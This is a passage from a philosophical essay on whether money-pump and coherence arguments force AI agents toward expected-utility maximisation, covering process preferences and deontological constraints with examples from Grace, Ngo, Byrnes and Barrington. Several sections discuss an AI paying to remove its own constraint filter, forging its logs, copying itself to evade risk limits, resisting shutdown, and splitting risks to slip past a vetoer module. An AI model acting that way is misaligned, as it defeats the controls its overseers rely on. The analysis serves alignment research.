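Sellers can still profit from an agent with process preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped someone who paid to fly to Paris and then paid again to fly home. The traveller is not worried, because she wanted to go to Paris for a bit and then come back, and the airline sold her that process. Likewise, the restaurant could charge for runs to the kitchen, and the host could charge his guest for insisting that she take the good chair. If no one else sells the process, the seller can charge the most the buyer will pay. The buyer still prefers the process to the money, so this is not exploitation in the sense used here.

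Once processes are for sale, however, a trader can money-pump someone whose preferences about them form a cycle. Suppose a diner prefers Ann to Ben as her waiter, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Ann. She has booked a table with Ann, and the restaurant charges a cent for each change of waiter. She pays to switch from Ann to Carla, then from Carla to Ben, and then from Ben back to Ann, so she ends up with her original booking and three cents less.

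The diner's preferences are about how the food reaches her table. The trades add three telephone calls to her history, but this does not protect her, because she doesn't care about the calls and the trades can restore the dinner service exactly as it was. The customer who enjoyed the runs escaped because each trade changed something he cared about. Process preferences therefore protect an agent only from pumps whose steps alter the process it has preferences about.

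### If an outcome can include anything

The customer's preferences were coherent once the description of the outcome included the waiter's runs. If we may add anything we like to the description, we can make every agent's preferences coherent. Bales gives the example of an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences look cyclic, but it may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These are preferences over six different things and contain no cycle. Somebody who wanted a banana for breakfast, a carrot for lunch and an apple for dinner would make the same trades and be satisfied.

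We can describe any behaviour, even twitching on the ground, as maximising expected utility. We assign a utility of 1 to the agent doing exactly what it did and 0 to everything else. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also counts as a maximiser, since every choice is as good as any other. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 to argue against the idea that coherence arguments show that intelligent systems will pursue goals.

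Bales therefore concludes that knowing only that an AI system maximises expected utility does not help us predict what it will do. Even if we also knew its utility function, we could still rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange beliefs to the system. For example, the first customer might dislike onions, value his money and be convinced that the third swap wins a prize.

In the comments on Grace's forum post, Shah says he was arguing against reasoning he had often heard, that a superintelligent agent will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, will therefore maximise expected utility, and will therefore seek resources and resist interference. The last step does not follow, since the twitching agent also satisfies the axioms. Shah accepts that the argument works for an agent that cares about things, provided those things are likely to be simple, but this means assuming from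 the start that the agent has goals.

The objection is as much a problem for money pump arguments as for prediction. If an apple at time 3 is a different outcome from an apple at time 1, then the victim of the fruit pump never paid for something it could have kept for free. Anyone who thinks exploitation makes agents coherent needs a reason to count the two apples as the same outcome.

### How finely to describe an outcome

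Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues that the simple approach of counting only states of the world at a single moment excludes ordinary goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't settle whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost or falsified. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

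Defining preferences over states at a moment does not even remove the original problem. A driver who goes round the bay and returns to San Francisco is slightly older, may be sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If preferences can depend on any such detail, he has not returned to the same state, and again no trade can show that he is incoherent. In practice we ignore these details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we usually say that she changed her mind, not that she has a settled preference for ice creams offered twice.

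Some people care about the whole course of events and also about what would have happened had they acted differently. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, describes a discussion with a friend, Barbara, that is going badly. You have decided to leave, and you would slam the door if you thought Barbara would have shouted at you had you stayed, but leave quietly if you thought she would have kept her voice down. Perea counts four possible consequences if we describe only what people actually do, and six if we also include what Barbara would have done had you stayed.

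Perea lets each player have a personal list of consequences, following the economist Peter Hammond, who held that the list should contain everything the decision maker might care about. Once the list is fixed, a player is inconsistent if they rank two strategies differently even though each consequence on the list is as likely under one as under the other. Gustafsson's requirement that outcomes capture everything the agent cares about works in the same way. Neither approach gives an outsider a way to determine what belongs on the list, and if the outsider may add to it after seeing what the agent does, any behavior can be counted as consistent.

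Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His traveller Maurice may then distinguish between staying at home and staying at home out of cowardice. Machina's mother may distinguish between winning a treat and being handed it, because fairness is a good reason to care. Outcomes that differ only in the exact order of someone's twitches count as the same, because that order is not a good reason to care. Whether the two apples count as different depends on what happened in between. Nobody has a reason to want an apple more just because it comes later, but having eaten a banana and a carrot in the meantime might be a reason. The rule therefore treats the agent's preferences as coherent if she ate each item, but as incoherent if she only held them.

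This is attractive as an account of rationality, but it needs a view about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms do not supply. People will disagree, for example, about whether the pleasure of making a waiter run is a good reason. The account is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent that cares about something pointless can still act on that preference. Grace gives the example of a creature that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days. Its preferences are odd but consistent, so it has no internal reason to change them.

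Other people may have a reason to change an agent's preferences about how an outcome comes about. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together. Grace points out that this gives the system's makers a motive to reform it. They do not distinguish between Tuesday balls and other balls, so they see the extra money as wasted.

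One of Ngo's critics suggested building this into the definition. Two histories would count as the same outcome unless some process that shapes agents, such as training or natural selection, is likely to treat them differently. No such process distinguishes one random order of twitches from another, so any outcome that includes the first order also includes the second. A utility function over these outcomes therefore can't single out what the agent happened to do, and the triviality objection fails. Ngo replied that the prediction now rests on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments don't add much.

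Ngo seems right about where the information comes from. The critic's proposal is still useful for asking how far exploitation can force preferences into coherence, because it makes the pressure depend on what someone other than the agent can notice and cares about. If a company's AI system enjoyed sending waiters to the kitchen, the system would lose nothing by its own standards, but the company would see that it had lost three cents and got no better pizza.

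### What the agent really prefers

Grace offers a different reply to Shah, arguing that an agent isn't necessarily coherent just because an observer can describe it that way. Suppose a creature called Alex twitches on the ground because it has several conflicting preferences. An observer could still say that Alex wants exactly those twitches. But if Alex notices the conflict and is able to change, it probably will, and its behaviour will change too.

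Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5, which wastes $52 a year. The program might enjoy agreeing to things or like prices with certain prime factors, and such preferences could explain its choices without any inconsistency. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

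Grace thinks that coherence arguments can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, as long as they make some behaviour more likely. She describes two parked cars that look identical from outside. The couple in one are chatting happily, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. She expects the second car to drive off eventually. Similarly, a creature that trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin.

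Ngo objects that Grace has not explained what an agent's real preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that something inside an agent may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that it is always better to have more. People can also be more or less healthy, and they die if they suffer too much damage, but it does not follow that they have a number of health points.

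Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that theorems of this kind would be very useful if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong, because health points don't describe cells or metabolic pathways. He thinks people who reason about the design of AI systems in terms of utility make a similar mistake.

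Ngo is right that Grace has no definition of preference independent of behaviour, but we can still tell the two customers apart by observing them "across a range of circumstances", as she puts it. We could move the kitchen hatch next to the table, so that nobody has to run when the customer swaps his pizza. We could also offer to send the waiter running to the kitchen to bring back the same pizza. A customer who is paying for entertainment will lose interest in the first case and pay in the second. A customer with cyclic tastes in pizza will keep paying in the first case and lose interest in the second. Someone determined to call the customer with cyclic tastes coherent could say that he enjoys swapping for its own sake, and after the next test could add that he enjoys it only when the toppings differ. Behaviour alone will never prove these explanations wrong, but they get longer with each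 test.

### Limits on complexity

Another possible answer to the triviality objection is to consider the length of the explanation. Suppose Alex twitches left or right once a second. A utility function that rewards exactly what Alex did in one hour must list 3,600 twitches, so it is as long as a record of the twitching, and it doesn't help predict the next twitch. By contrast, "He enjoys making waiters run" is short and predicts what the customer will do in a restaurant he has never visited.

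Bales thinks that considering only relatively simple utility functions might rescue the claim that expected utility theory is informative. Simple functions are easier to compute with, and successful agents may tend to favor simplicity. Another possibility is to study current AI techniques and assume that later systems will descend from them. With either approach, the restriction has to be true of the systems we want to predict. The original argument was appealing because it seemed to need almost no knowledge of future AI systems, and both approaches give up that advantage.

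Even a correct restriction might tell us little of importance. Bales says one might reach the conclusions that worry people by arguing that AI systems will have goals with a broad scope. His example is a utility function that gives one unit for each game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. A system with that goal would have a use for more resources and a reason to survive. But if we knew that much about the goal, we might not need the theory. Bales wonders whether knowing what AI systems will aim at matters more than knowing whether they fit a particular mathematical model, and he recommends using several kinds of model together.

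Limiting how complex preferences can be does not favour preferences about future states over preferences about processes. Wanting a fair toss, or wanting humans to remain in control, is no more complicated than wanting a great many paperclips. An agent with simple process preferences can still waste money. If the customer could make the waiter run by asking for free tap water, he would be foolish to pay a cent each time for pizza. Coherence requires him to make the waiter run as cheaply as he can, but it does not require him to want something else.

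However, the simplicity of a description in English is only a rough guide. An AI system has to represent "humans remain in control" in some form, and Byrnes considers it an open question how a system would learn such a concept and what it would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down.

### Records of the past

One of Byrnes's critics doubted whether process preferences are separate from preferences about future states, because future states contain records of the past. If someone wrote down every event in a logbook as it happened, an agent that cares about how things happen could instead care about what the logbook will contain at some later date, which is a fact about a future state. The critic granted that this works only if the records are accurate, but thought the world contains too many records for anyone to alter them all consistently without being noticed.

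The critic also thought the distinction depends on how we divide up time. A pupil who loves history lessons may treat a lesson as a single state and try to be in it, while one who wants an evenly balanced day cares about the order of the lessons. But the history lesson is itself a series of events. The critic therefore wanted to speak simply of preferences over outcomes, and to accept that it takes judgement to say what counts as an outcome.

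Byrnes accepts that if the laws of physics are reversible, the complete state of the universe at midnight on 1 January 2050 determines everything that happened before, so any ranking of histories up to that moment can be translated into a ranking of states at that moment. But he considers this a technicality. After translation, an agent that prefers to tell the truth now would have an unimaginably complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. Nobody could predict its behaviour from that description, and it would not behave like an agent with a plan for 2050.

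Byrnes considers two extreme cases for the logbook. If an agent that cares about the logbook's contents can tamper with them, it will, and it will look like any other agent pursuing a future goal. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, the agent can get the right entry only by making the right thing happen. Byrnes thinks it is then more helpful to say that the agent cares about history, and that the logbook is a detail of how its designers gave it that preference.

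The difference matters for exploitation because a record can be changed back to an earlier state, even though the events it describes can't be undone. Suppose the customer wants only a receipt that shows three runs to the kitchen. A forger who charges less than three cents can sell him one without the waiter making any runs. The forger can also erase entries and write them in again, so if the customer's preferences about what the receipt shows form a cycle, the forger can lead him around it and return the receipt to its original wording. A customer who cares about the runs themselves would not knowingly buy a forgery. Byrnes makes a similar point about Sally, who wants to save the rainforest and would refuse a machine that merely made her believe she had saved it. Someone could still deceive Sally or the customer with false evidence, but coherent agents can be deceived that way too.

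Most real records fall between Byrnes's two extremes, since people can falsify them with some effort and some risk of discovery. As long as the effort and risk of falsifying a record outweigh the effort of doing what it describes, an agent that cares about the record will behave much like one that cares about the past. The two agents will behave differently once forgery becomes easy and safe, which might happen quite early for a capable AI system with access to its own logs.

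## Deontological constraints

The customer who enjoyed the waiter's runs would have stopped paying at a high enough price. An agent with a deontological constraint is stricter and will not do a certain kind of act, such as killing, even when the act would lead to better results. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to have such constraints.

If an AI system wants to kill millions of people, it is much more likely that its goals have gone wrong than that it has correctly worked out that this would be for the best. A prohibition on such killing would therefore almost always improve its behaviour, whatever its goals were. Barrington adds that even a system with a correct theory of value might do something terrible. If future technology could create beings who turn the same resources into far more happiness than humans do, a system that maximised happiness would have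 a reason to replace us with them. Its designers could teach it that humans are worth more, but if that were false, the system might infer other false things from it. A constraint could stop the system from replacing us without requiring it to believe anything false.

This works only if capable agents keep their constraints. Whether exploitation gives them a reason to drop a constraint depends on the constraint's form. For example, a program that buys used laptops for a company might have a constraint against buying stolen ones.

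| Form of constraint | How the program chooses | Would it buy a lot with one stolen laptop to save $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | It strikes stolen laptops off its list of options, then picks the best of what remains | No |
| Lexical preference | It minimises the expected number of stolen laptops it buys, and considers money only to break ties | No |
| Finite weight | It treats each stolen laptop as a loss of, say, $1,000 | Yes |

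A filter and a lexical preference can still lead to different choices. If buying one stolen laptop today would keep the program from having to buy five tomorrow, the program will buy it under the lexical preference but refuse under the filter. If every option involves a stolen laptop, the program will choose the option with the fewest under the lexical preference, but the filter rules out every option, so the program needs a further rule to choose.

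### Filters

Suppose the program buys a legitimate laptop for $400 when it could have bought a stolen one for $300. Barrington argues that an agent with an absolute duty does not judge acts only by their outcomes, so refusing to violate the duty does not make it worse off by its own standards. On this view, the program has not wasted the extra $100, though it would seem to have if we considered only the laptop and the money. Barrington's argument resembles the restaurant customer's defence that the runs were part of the outcome. We can test it in the same way, by seeing whether the program will buy a legitimate laptop for $300.

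A filter doesn't need this defence. A money pump consists of choices among available options, and the filter removed the $300 laptop before the program chose. The program is an ordinary maximiser over the remaining options, so no series of permitted swaps can return it to its starting point with less money.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers agents that escape exploitation by making themselves unable to depart from a plan. He doubts that adopting a plan removes anyone's ability to abandon it. If it did, he says, binding oneself would be an extra option in the original problem, and the exploiter could make that option too expensive. Neither objection applies to a filter that the program's designers installed before the first offer, but the second does apply to an agent that tries to install a filter when it sees an exploiter coming.

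But having a filter doesn't give the program a reason to keep it. If someone offered to remove the filter for $5, the program would accept, because it would then save $100 on the next laptop. It might also hire a buyer willing to do what the filter forbids. Neither is a money pump, since the program gains by its own preferences. To prevent both, the filter must also forbid tampering with the filter and getting others to do what it forbids.

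### Duties that outrank everything else

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for the lexical form in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They want an instruction to shut down to have lexical priority over an AI system's other tasks. If obedience had only a large finite value, a valuable enough task would make evading shutdown permissible.

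Giving a violation infinite disvalue does not achieve the same result as a lexical preference, as *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) explains. If buying a stolen laptop had a utility of minus infinity, any option with any chance of it would have an expected utility of minus infinity. The program would then be indifferent between a 1% chance of buying a stolen laptop and a certainty of buying one. A lexical preference avoids this by scoring the duty separately from everything else and comparing the duty scores first.

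Lexical preferences violate continuity. Suppose the program prefers an honestly bought laptop at $400 to one at $401, and prefers either to a stolen one. Continuity requires it to accept some small enough risk of getting a stolen laptop to save the dollar. But any such risk lowers the duty score, so the program accepts none.

If a seller offers a certificate that removes all doubt about a laptop's origin, the program will pay a penny for it whether the risk that the laptop is stolen is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The program isn't guaranteed a loss, since each penny buys an outcome the program prefers. If 10,000 programs each pay to avoid a 0.01% risk, about one of them will have avoided a stolen laptop. By contrast, if the dean leads 10,000 candidates with cyclic preferences through his contracts, every one of them loses $60.

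Gustafsson nevertheless thinks it is irrational to pay a fixed price however small the risk becomes. Someone might object that one outcome can be infinitely better than another, but he answers that an agent with such preferences should pay any finite sum, not just a penny, for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chances, which seems fanatical.

Fanaticism would be a bigger problem for the program than the pennies. Almost every act carries some risk of violating a duty, so the duty scores will almost never tie, and money will almost never affect the program's choices. Barrington quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's remark that people with such a view would "have to stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

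An adversary probably can't take everything such an agent owns by promising to prevent a violation. Bales discusses a similar offer, in which someone promises an agent infinite value for £100. Accepting is probably not the best way to pursue infinite value with £100, especially as the person may be lying. Likewise, if the laptop program can buy either a stranger's dubious certificate or a database of stolen serial numbers at the same price, it will buy the database if that reduces the risk of a violation more.

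The same reasoning limits quasi-exploitation. The program will not spend a penny to avoid a tiny risk here if that penny could do more to prevent a violation elsewhere. So it will keep paying the same price as the risk shrinks only if it has no better way to use the money to keep the duty.

A lexical preference can satisfy the other three axioms: completeness, transitivity and independence. Each prospect has a duty score and a money score. The program can always compare two pairs of scores, and the resulting ranking has no cycles. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides does not change which ranks higher. The program is therefore safe from the money pumps for these three axioms, although it has no ordinary utility function. Exploitation in the strict sense gives it no reason to become an expected utility maximiser.

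### Limits on risk

An agent with an absolute duty has to tolerate some risk of violating it to avoid paralysis. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three policies. The first tolerates no risk, which leaves the agent able to do almost nothing. The second applies the duty only when a violation is certain, which is almost never. The third sets a limit on the risk, so that good enough results can justify a risk below the limit but nothing can justify one above it.

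Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for such limits. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you are not sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose you may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is low enough. If two such skiers each threaten a different group, the rule might allow you to shoot each one but forbid you to shoot both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is over the limit.

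The problem grows with the number of acts. Suppose the laptop program has a 1% limit and each laptop has an independent 0.5% chance of being stolen. If it buys n laptops, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Laptops bought | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | just under 1% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |

If the program applies its limit to each purchase separately, it may buy all 100, though it would refuse any single purchase with a 39% risk.

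A trader can turn this into a guaranteed loss. He offers 100 contracts at the market price, with delivery next week, and pays the program a $1 bonus for signing each. The program signs them all and collects $100. He then offers to cancel the whole order for $101. The program now has to decide about the order as a whole, which is far over its limit, so it pays. It ends up with no laptops and $1 less than it started with.

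An agent that knows about the scheme in advance can escape. It will sign two contracts and stop, because two are just within the limit and a third would force it to pay for the cancellation. It keeps both laptops and makes $2.

A more general solution is to count the risks the agent has already taken. Barrington suggests making the limit stricter after each risky act. But the agent then needs a memory, as the owner of the egg did. If it made fifty copies of itself and each copy had its own 1% allowance, the copies could buy 100 laptops between them and still run the 39% risk.

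Repeated risks also eventually use up a cumulative limit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Huemer points out that any workable system of criminal justice will almost certainly punish some innocent people. If judges convict 10,000 people and are 99% sure of each one's guilt, they should expect about 100 to be innocent. Under a limit on total risk, the courts would soon have to close. If the limit resets each year, the courts can stay open, but a patient trader can stay under it by spreading his contracts over many years.

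The risk of a single act can also be divided up. Barrington describes military commanders who ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Boris wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and killing 100 civilians, and his rule forbids the test. Doris's missile is just as likely to malfunction, but if it does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Each possibility has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and fires.

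*Absolutist AI* avoids this by rounding expectations instead of probabilities. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 for both commanders, so they get the same answer. The agent rounds the expected seriousness of its violations to the nearest multiple of some number, compares the rounded results, and uses ordinary expected value to break ties. If the laptop program rounds to the nearest 0.02, an expected 0.005 stolen laptops becomes zero, while 0.015 becomes 0.02. An act with a tiny chance of killing a billion people is less likely to round to zero, because the large number of deaths raises the expectation.

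### Paying not to know

Agents that round in this way violate the sure-thing principle, by which if you ought to do something when an event occurs, and also when it doesn't, then you ought to do it when you don't know whether it occurs. The principle is closely related to the independence axiom. Barrington's example is Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber and knows that exactly one chamber is loaded.

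| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | He kills Amber | Amber gets a small fright |
| Ronnie doesn't pull | Many people die | Nothing happens |

Suppose a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero. If enough lives are at stake, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. But he ought not to if he knew which chamber was loaded. If it was Chamber 1, he would be certain to kill Amber, and if it was any other, he would frighten her for nothing. Barrington argues that this makes sense for someone with an absolute duty. While Ronnie is uncertain, the risk is too small for the duty to apply, but the possible deaths still give him a reason to act.

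Someone can exploit this uncertainty with a version of Gustafsson's money pump for independence. Suppose a bystander has checked the revolver and is about to tell Ronnie whether Chamber 1 is loaded. Ronnie foresees that he won't pull the trigger once he knows, whatever the answer is. He would rather pull it without knowing, so he pays the bystander a dollar to keep quiet. But he could have listened and then pulled the trigger anyway, which would have had the same effect on Amber and everyone else and let him keep his dollar. Foresight doesn't protect Ronnie from this pump, because he pays to avoid the choice he foresees making.

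Whether the dollar is a loss by Ronnie's own standards depends on what his duty forbids. If it forbids knowingly killing, the free plan has a 1% chance of requiring him to violate it, and the dollar buys him a way to avoid that. If it forbids killing, knowingly or not, and rounding is only his method of coping with risk, then both plans carry the same 1% chance of killing Amber. In that case he has paid for nothing, and Barrington's reply that absolutists don't judge acts only by outcomes doesn't change that.

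This matters even if Ronnie is not exploited, because a constraint that depends on probability gives an agent a reason to stay ignorant. The laptop program might avoid a free check of serial numbers, since it would have to refuse the laptops if the check raised the risk above its limit. Applying the limit to whole plans instead could let Ronnie listen and then pull the trigger whatever he heard. But he would have to carry on even after learning that he was about to kill Amber, which most people would want the constraint to prevent.

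### Finite weights

If the laptop program treats each stolen laptop as a loss of $1,000, it can satisfy all four axioms, provided its outcomes include how many stolen laptops it bought. A money pump then can't exploit it. The program no longer has an absolute constraint against buying stolen laptops, since a seller can get it to take one by offering a big enough discount, but it prefers the result when that happens.

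Many philosophers think that moral constraints have weight, but that a greater benefit doesn't always justify violating them. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) considers the view that certain ways of harming a person are wrong even when they produce a greater but comparable benefit for someone else. In his example, Mary works at a prison where two people are being unjustly tortured. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials.

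| What Mary does | Effect on prisoner A | Effect on prisoner B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | 1 unit worse | 2 units better |
| Turns the second dial | 2 units better | 1 unit worse |
| Turns both | 1 unit better | 1 unit better |

Turning the first dial seems wrong because it increases A's torture in order to help B. Once Mary has turned it, turning the second seems wrong for the same reason. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, then it seems wrong to do both. Yet turning both dials helps both prisoners. Huemer also argues that whether Mary acts wrongly can't depend on whether we count her behaviour as one act or two. He concludes that we should take seriously the consequentialist view, on which Mary may turn either dial.

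One reply is that turning the second dial compensates A for the harm Mary has done. Huemer answers that she may not compensate A at B's expense, just as someone who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to repay the first. Another reply is that each prisoner would consent to being harmed provided that Mary turns both dials. But a prisoner who deserves no torture might refuse to consent to any increase, and then Mary could do nothing, even though both prisoners would prefer that she turn both dials. A third reply is that the constraint exempts harms that are part of a set of acts benefiting everyone. Huemer then imagines Mary turning one dial now and the other ten years later, at a different prison that happens to hold the same two people. He thinks most deontologists would call both acts wrong, and he sees no reason why a shorter delay should change that.

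A forum post, *The biggest problem with deontology*, gives a version with money. One computer program takes $1 from A and gives B $2, and another takes $1 from B and gives A $2. Running both would leave A and B each $1 richer, so if you refuse to run either, they each miss out on $1.

These agents miss out on gains, like the committee that vetoed changes of pizza, but nobody can lead them into a guaranteed loss. Mary will not turn either dial, and if somebody else turned one, she would not turn it back, because that would also harm one prisoner to help the other. A trader could charge her a dollar for a bar that turns both dials at once. She would pay only if she thought that turning both dials in one act differed morally from turning them in two, and then she would get something for her dollar. If she agreed with Huemer that it makes no difference, she would turn both dials by hand.

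In *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality*, Willenken (2012) makes what looks like a more dangerous claim, that almost anything we would recognise as commonsense morality generates cycles. In a cycle, someone has stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. We can construct a simple case with a nurse who has three plans for sharing out pain relief.

| Plan | Hours of relief for Dora | For Emil | For Fay |
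|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the nurse thinks it is worse to take two hours of relief from one patient than to take one hour from each of two others. Changing from A to B would take two hours from Dora and give the others one each, so she prefers A to B. Similarly, she prefers B to C because changing to C would take two hours from Emil, and C to A because changing to A would take two hours from Fay. If she will pay to move to an option she prefers, an administrator can charge her a dollar to move from B to A, another to move from A to C, and a third to move from C back to B. She then has $3 less, and her patients get the same relief as before.

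She would avoid this pump if she had only a constraint against taking relief from one patient to give it to another. Each of the six possible changes takes relief from someone, so she would refuse them all and keep her first plan. The pump works because she treats her moral reasons as preferences she will pay to satisfy.

Critics deny that the cycles are real. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) argues that they appear only if we divide up acts in an unusual way. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, argues that the cycles come from incomplete descriptions of the cases. In the nurse's case, choosing plan A over B might count as a different act from choosing it over C, as with Maurice and his holidays. This distinction could defend the nurse against a charge of irrationality. But unless she thinks the three changes did some good in themselves, she still has reason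 to regret the $3.

### Training a constraint

Barrington argues that coherence pressure does not affect constraints if developers train them into an AI system in the right way, and suggests two methods of training them. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward.

With a risk-sensitive reward, the trainer penalises the system for taking too great a risk, whatever the outcome. Suppose a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary system is rewarded when the patient recovers and heavily penalised when the patient dies. Under Barrington's method, the system is penalised for prescribing the drug even when it works.

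The other method uses two modules. A maximiser proposes acts, and a vetoer blocks any that it rates as too risky. Barrington reports that researchers have used a similar design successfully in limited settings.

According to the coherence argument, an exploitable system will miss rewards and change its behaviour as a result. Barrington replies that this assumes reward depends only on the value of outcomes. A system with a risk-sensitive reward would lose reward by violating its duty, so the system learns to fulfil that duty. With the other design, the maximiser learns that proposing forbidden acts brings no reward.

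This is a good answer to the claim that training must remove constraints, but it does not show that the system maximises nothing. A system that learns perfectly from a risk-sensitive reward maximises expected reward. Suppose it can receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and values reward at each later step 1% less than at the step before. All its future rewards are worth at most 100 (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …). If it can always avoid a violation, a penalty of more than 100 will always deter it. A finite weight can therefore work like an absolute constraint if the system's possible gains have an upper limit. The pressure towards coherence still applies to such a system, but it favours keeping the duty.

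Training on this reward may also lead the system to waste money. If Ronnie were an AI system trained this way, he would be penalized for pulling the trigger if he knew that Chamber 1 was loaded, but not if he didn't know. Paying the bystander to keep quiet would earn him more reward than listening, so training would encourage the payment. The pressure to stop paying would have to come from someone else, such as an owner who noticed the missing money. Barrington's argument concerns pressure from the reward and does not rule out pressure from owners or competitors.

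The two-module design has the weakness of any filter, since the maximiser still values what the forbidden acts would achieve. It gains whenever the vetoer mistakenly allows one, and would gain by splitting a large risk into 100 small ones if the vetoer judged each proposal separately. Barrington acknowledges that such systems will look for loopholes, so designers must specify the duties precisely and train the system thoroughly to follow them. Loophole-seeking seems a more serious threat than money pumps because it needs no outside exploiter. Whether constraints weaken in real systems is an empirical question.

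### Leverage over a predictable refuser

A rival can also profit from a constraint without finding any inconsistency in the agent's preferences. Suppose the laptop program is about to buy a lot of fifty laptops for $5,000 less than they are worth. A competitor who wants the lot and knows about the constraint slips a stolen laptop into it and sends the program the police report. The program withdraws, and the competitor buys the lot at the low price.

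The competitor made the program lose a $5,000 bargain, but he did not exploit it in the sense used here. The program did not pay for something it could have kept for free, and it never acted against its own ranking, which puts losing the bargain above buying a stolen laptop. The competitor had leverage because he could predict what the program would refuse to do and arrange for it to face that choice.

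Leverage, like threats and lies, also works on coherent agents, but how well it works depends on how much weight the agent gives to what it wants to avoid. A program that treats each stolen laptop as a loss of $1,000 would still buy the lot with one stolen laptop in it, and the competitor would have to add at least six to be sure of preventing the purchase. If the program has a filter or a lexical preference against stolen laptops, one is enough, however good the bargain.

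An exploiter's leverage also depends on whose acts the constraint covers. Suppose a thief threatens to sell a stolen laptop to somebody else unless the program pays him. If the program's constraint covers only its own purchases, it has no reason to pay. If it has a lexical preference for fewer stolen sales by anyone, it may pay everything it has, unless it could prevent more such sales by spending the money elsewhere. An exploiter can therefore easily use a constraint on the agent's own acts to obstruct the agent, but will find it hard to use for blackmail.

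The program could make the competitor's job harder by keeping its constraint secret. But the company that owns it may want others to know that the program refuses stolen goods, and people who want safe AI systems want to be able to predict what those systems will refuse to do. A competitor can exploit the same predictability. If the company loses enough bargains, it may relax the constraint, but making the program's preferences more coherent would not have prevented any of those losses.

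## Preferences over states that cannot be traded

The competitor could use the laptop program's constraint against it because he could get a stolen laptop and put it in the lot. But agents also care about many things that nobody can control. A person may prefer that the First World War had never happened, or that a galaxy she will never visit is a ring rather than a spiral. Nobody can sell her either of these, so if her preferences about such things form a cycle, it seems that nobody can exploit it.

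No philosopher seems to have defended this exemption as a general thesis. It extends the earlier point that arguments for coherence need a resource in which to measure an agent's losses. If an agent can't spend any resource to get from one state to another, there is no spending to add up.

### Why a trade can fail

States can be untradeable for quite different reasons, and each reason removes a different part of the money pump.

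| Why nobody can trade the state | Example | What the pump lacks |
|---|---|---|
| It is fixed | Whether yesterday's operation lasted four hours | A swap, since nobody can replace one past with another |
| It is out of causal reach | The shape of a galaxy that is receding too fast for any probe to catch | A supplier |
| Nobody can verify it | Whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died | A bet that pays out |
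| Selling it destroys it | A friendship | A way back, since nobody can sell the friendship back |
| Law or custom forbids the exchange | A kidney | A payment that the exploiter may accept |

Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the number of hairs on Caesar's head was even, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it was odd. In an ordinary Dutch book, a bookmaker would sell her both tickets for $1.20, pay a dollar on the winning one and keep 20 cents. Here nobody can find out which ticket won, so he never pays and keeps the whole $1.20. But he would also keep the whole dollar from a coherent person who bought both tickets at 50 cents each. Both customers lose because they expected the tickets to pay, and coherent beliefs about Caesar's hairs would not have prevented the loss.

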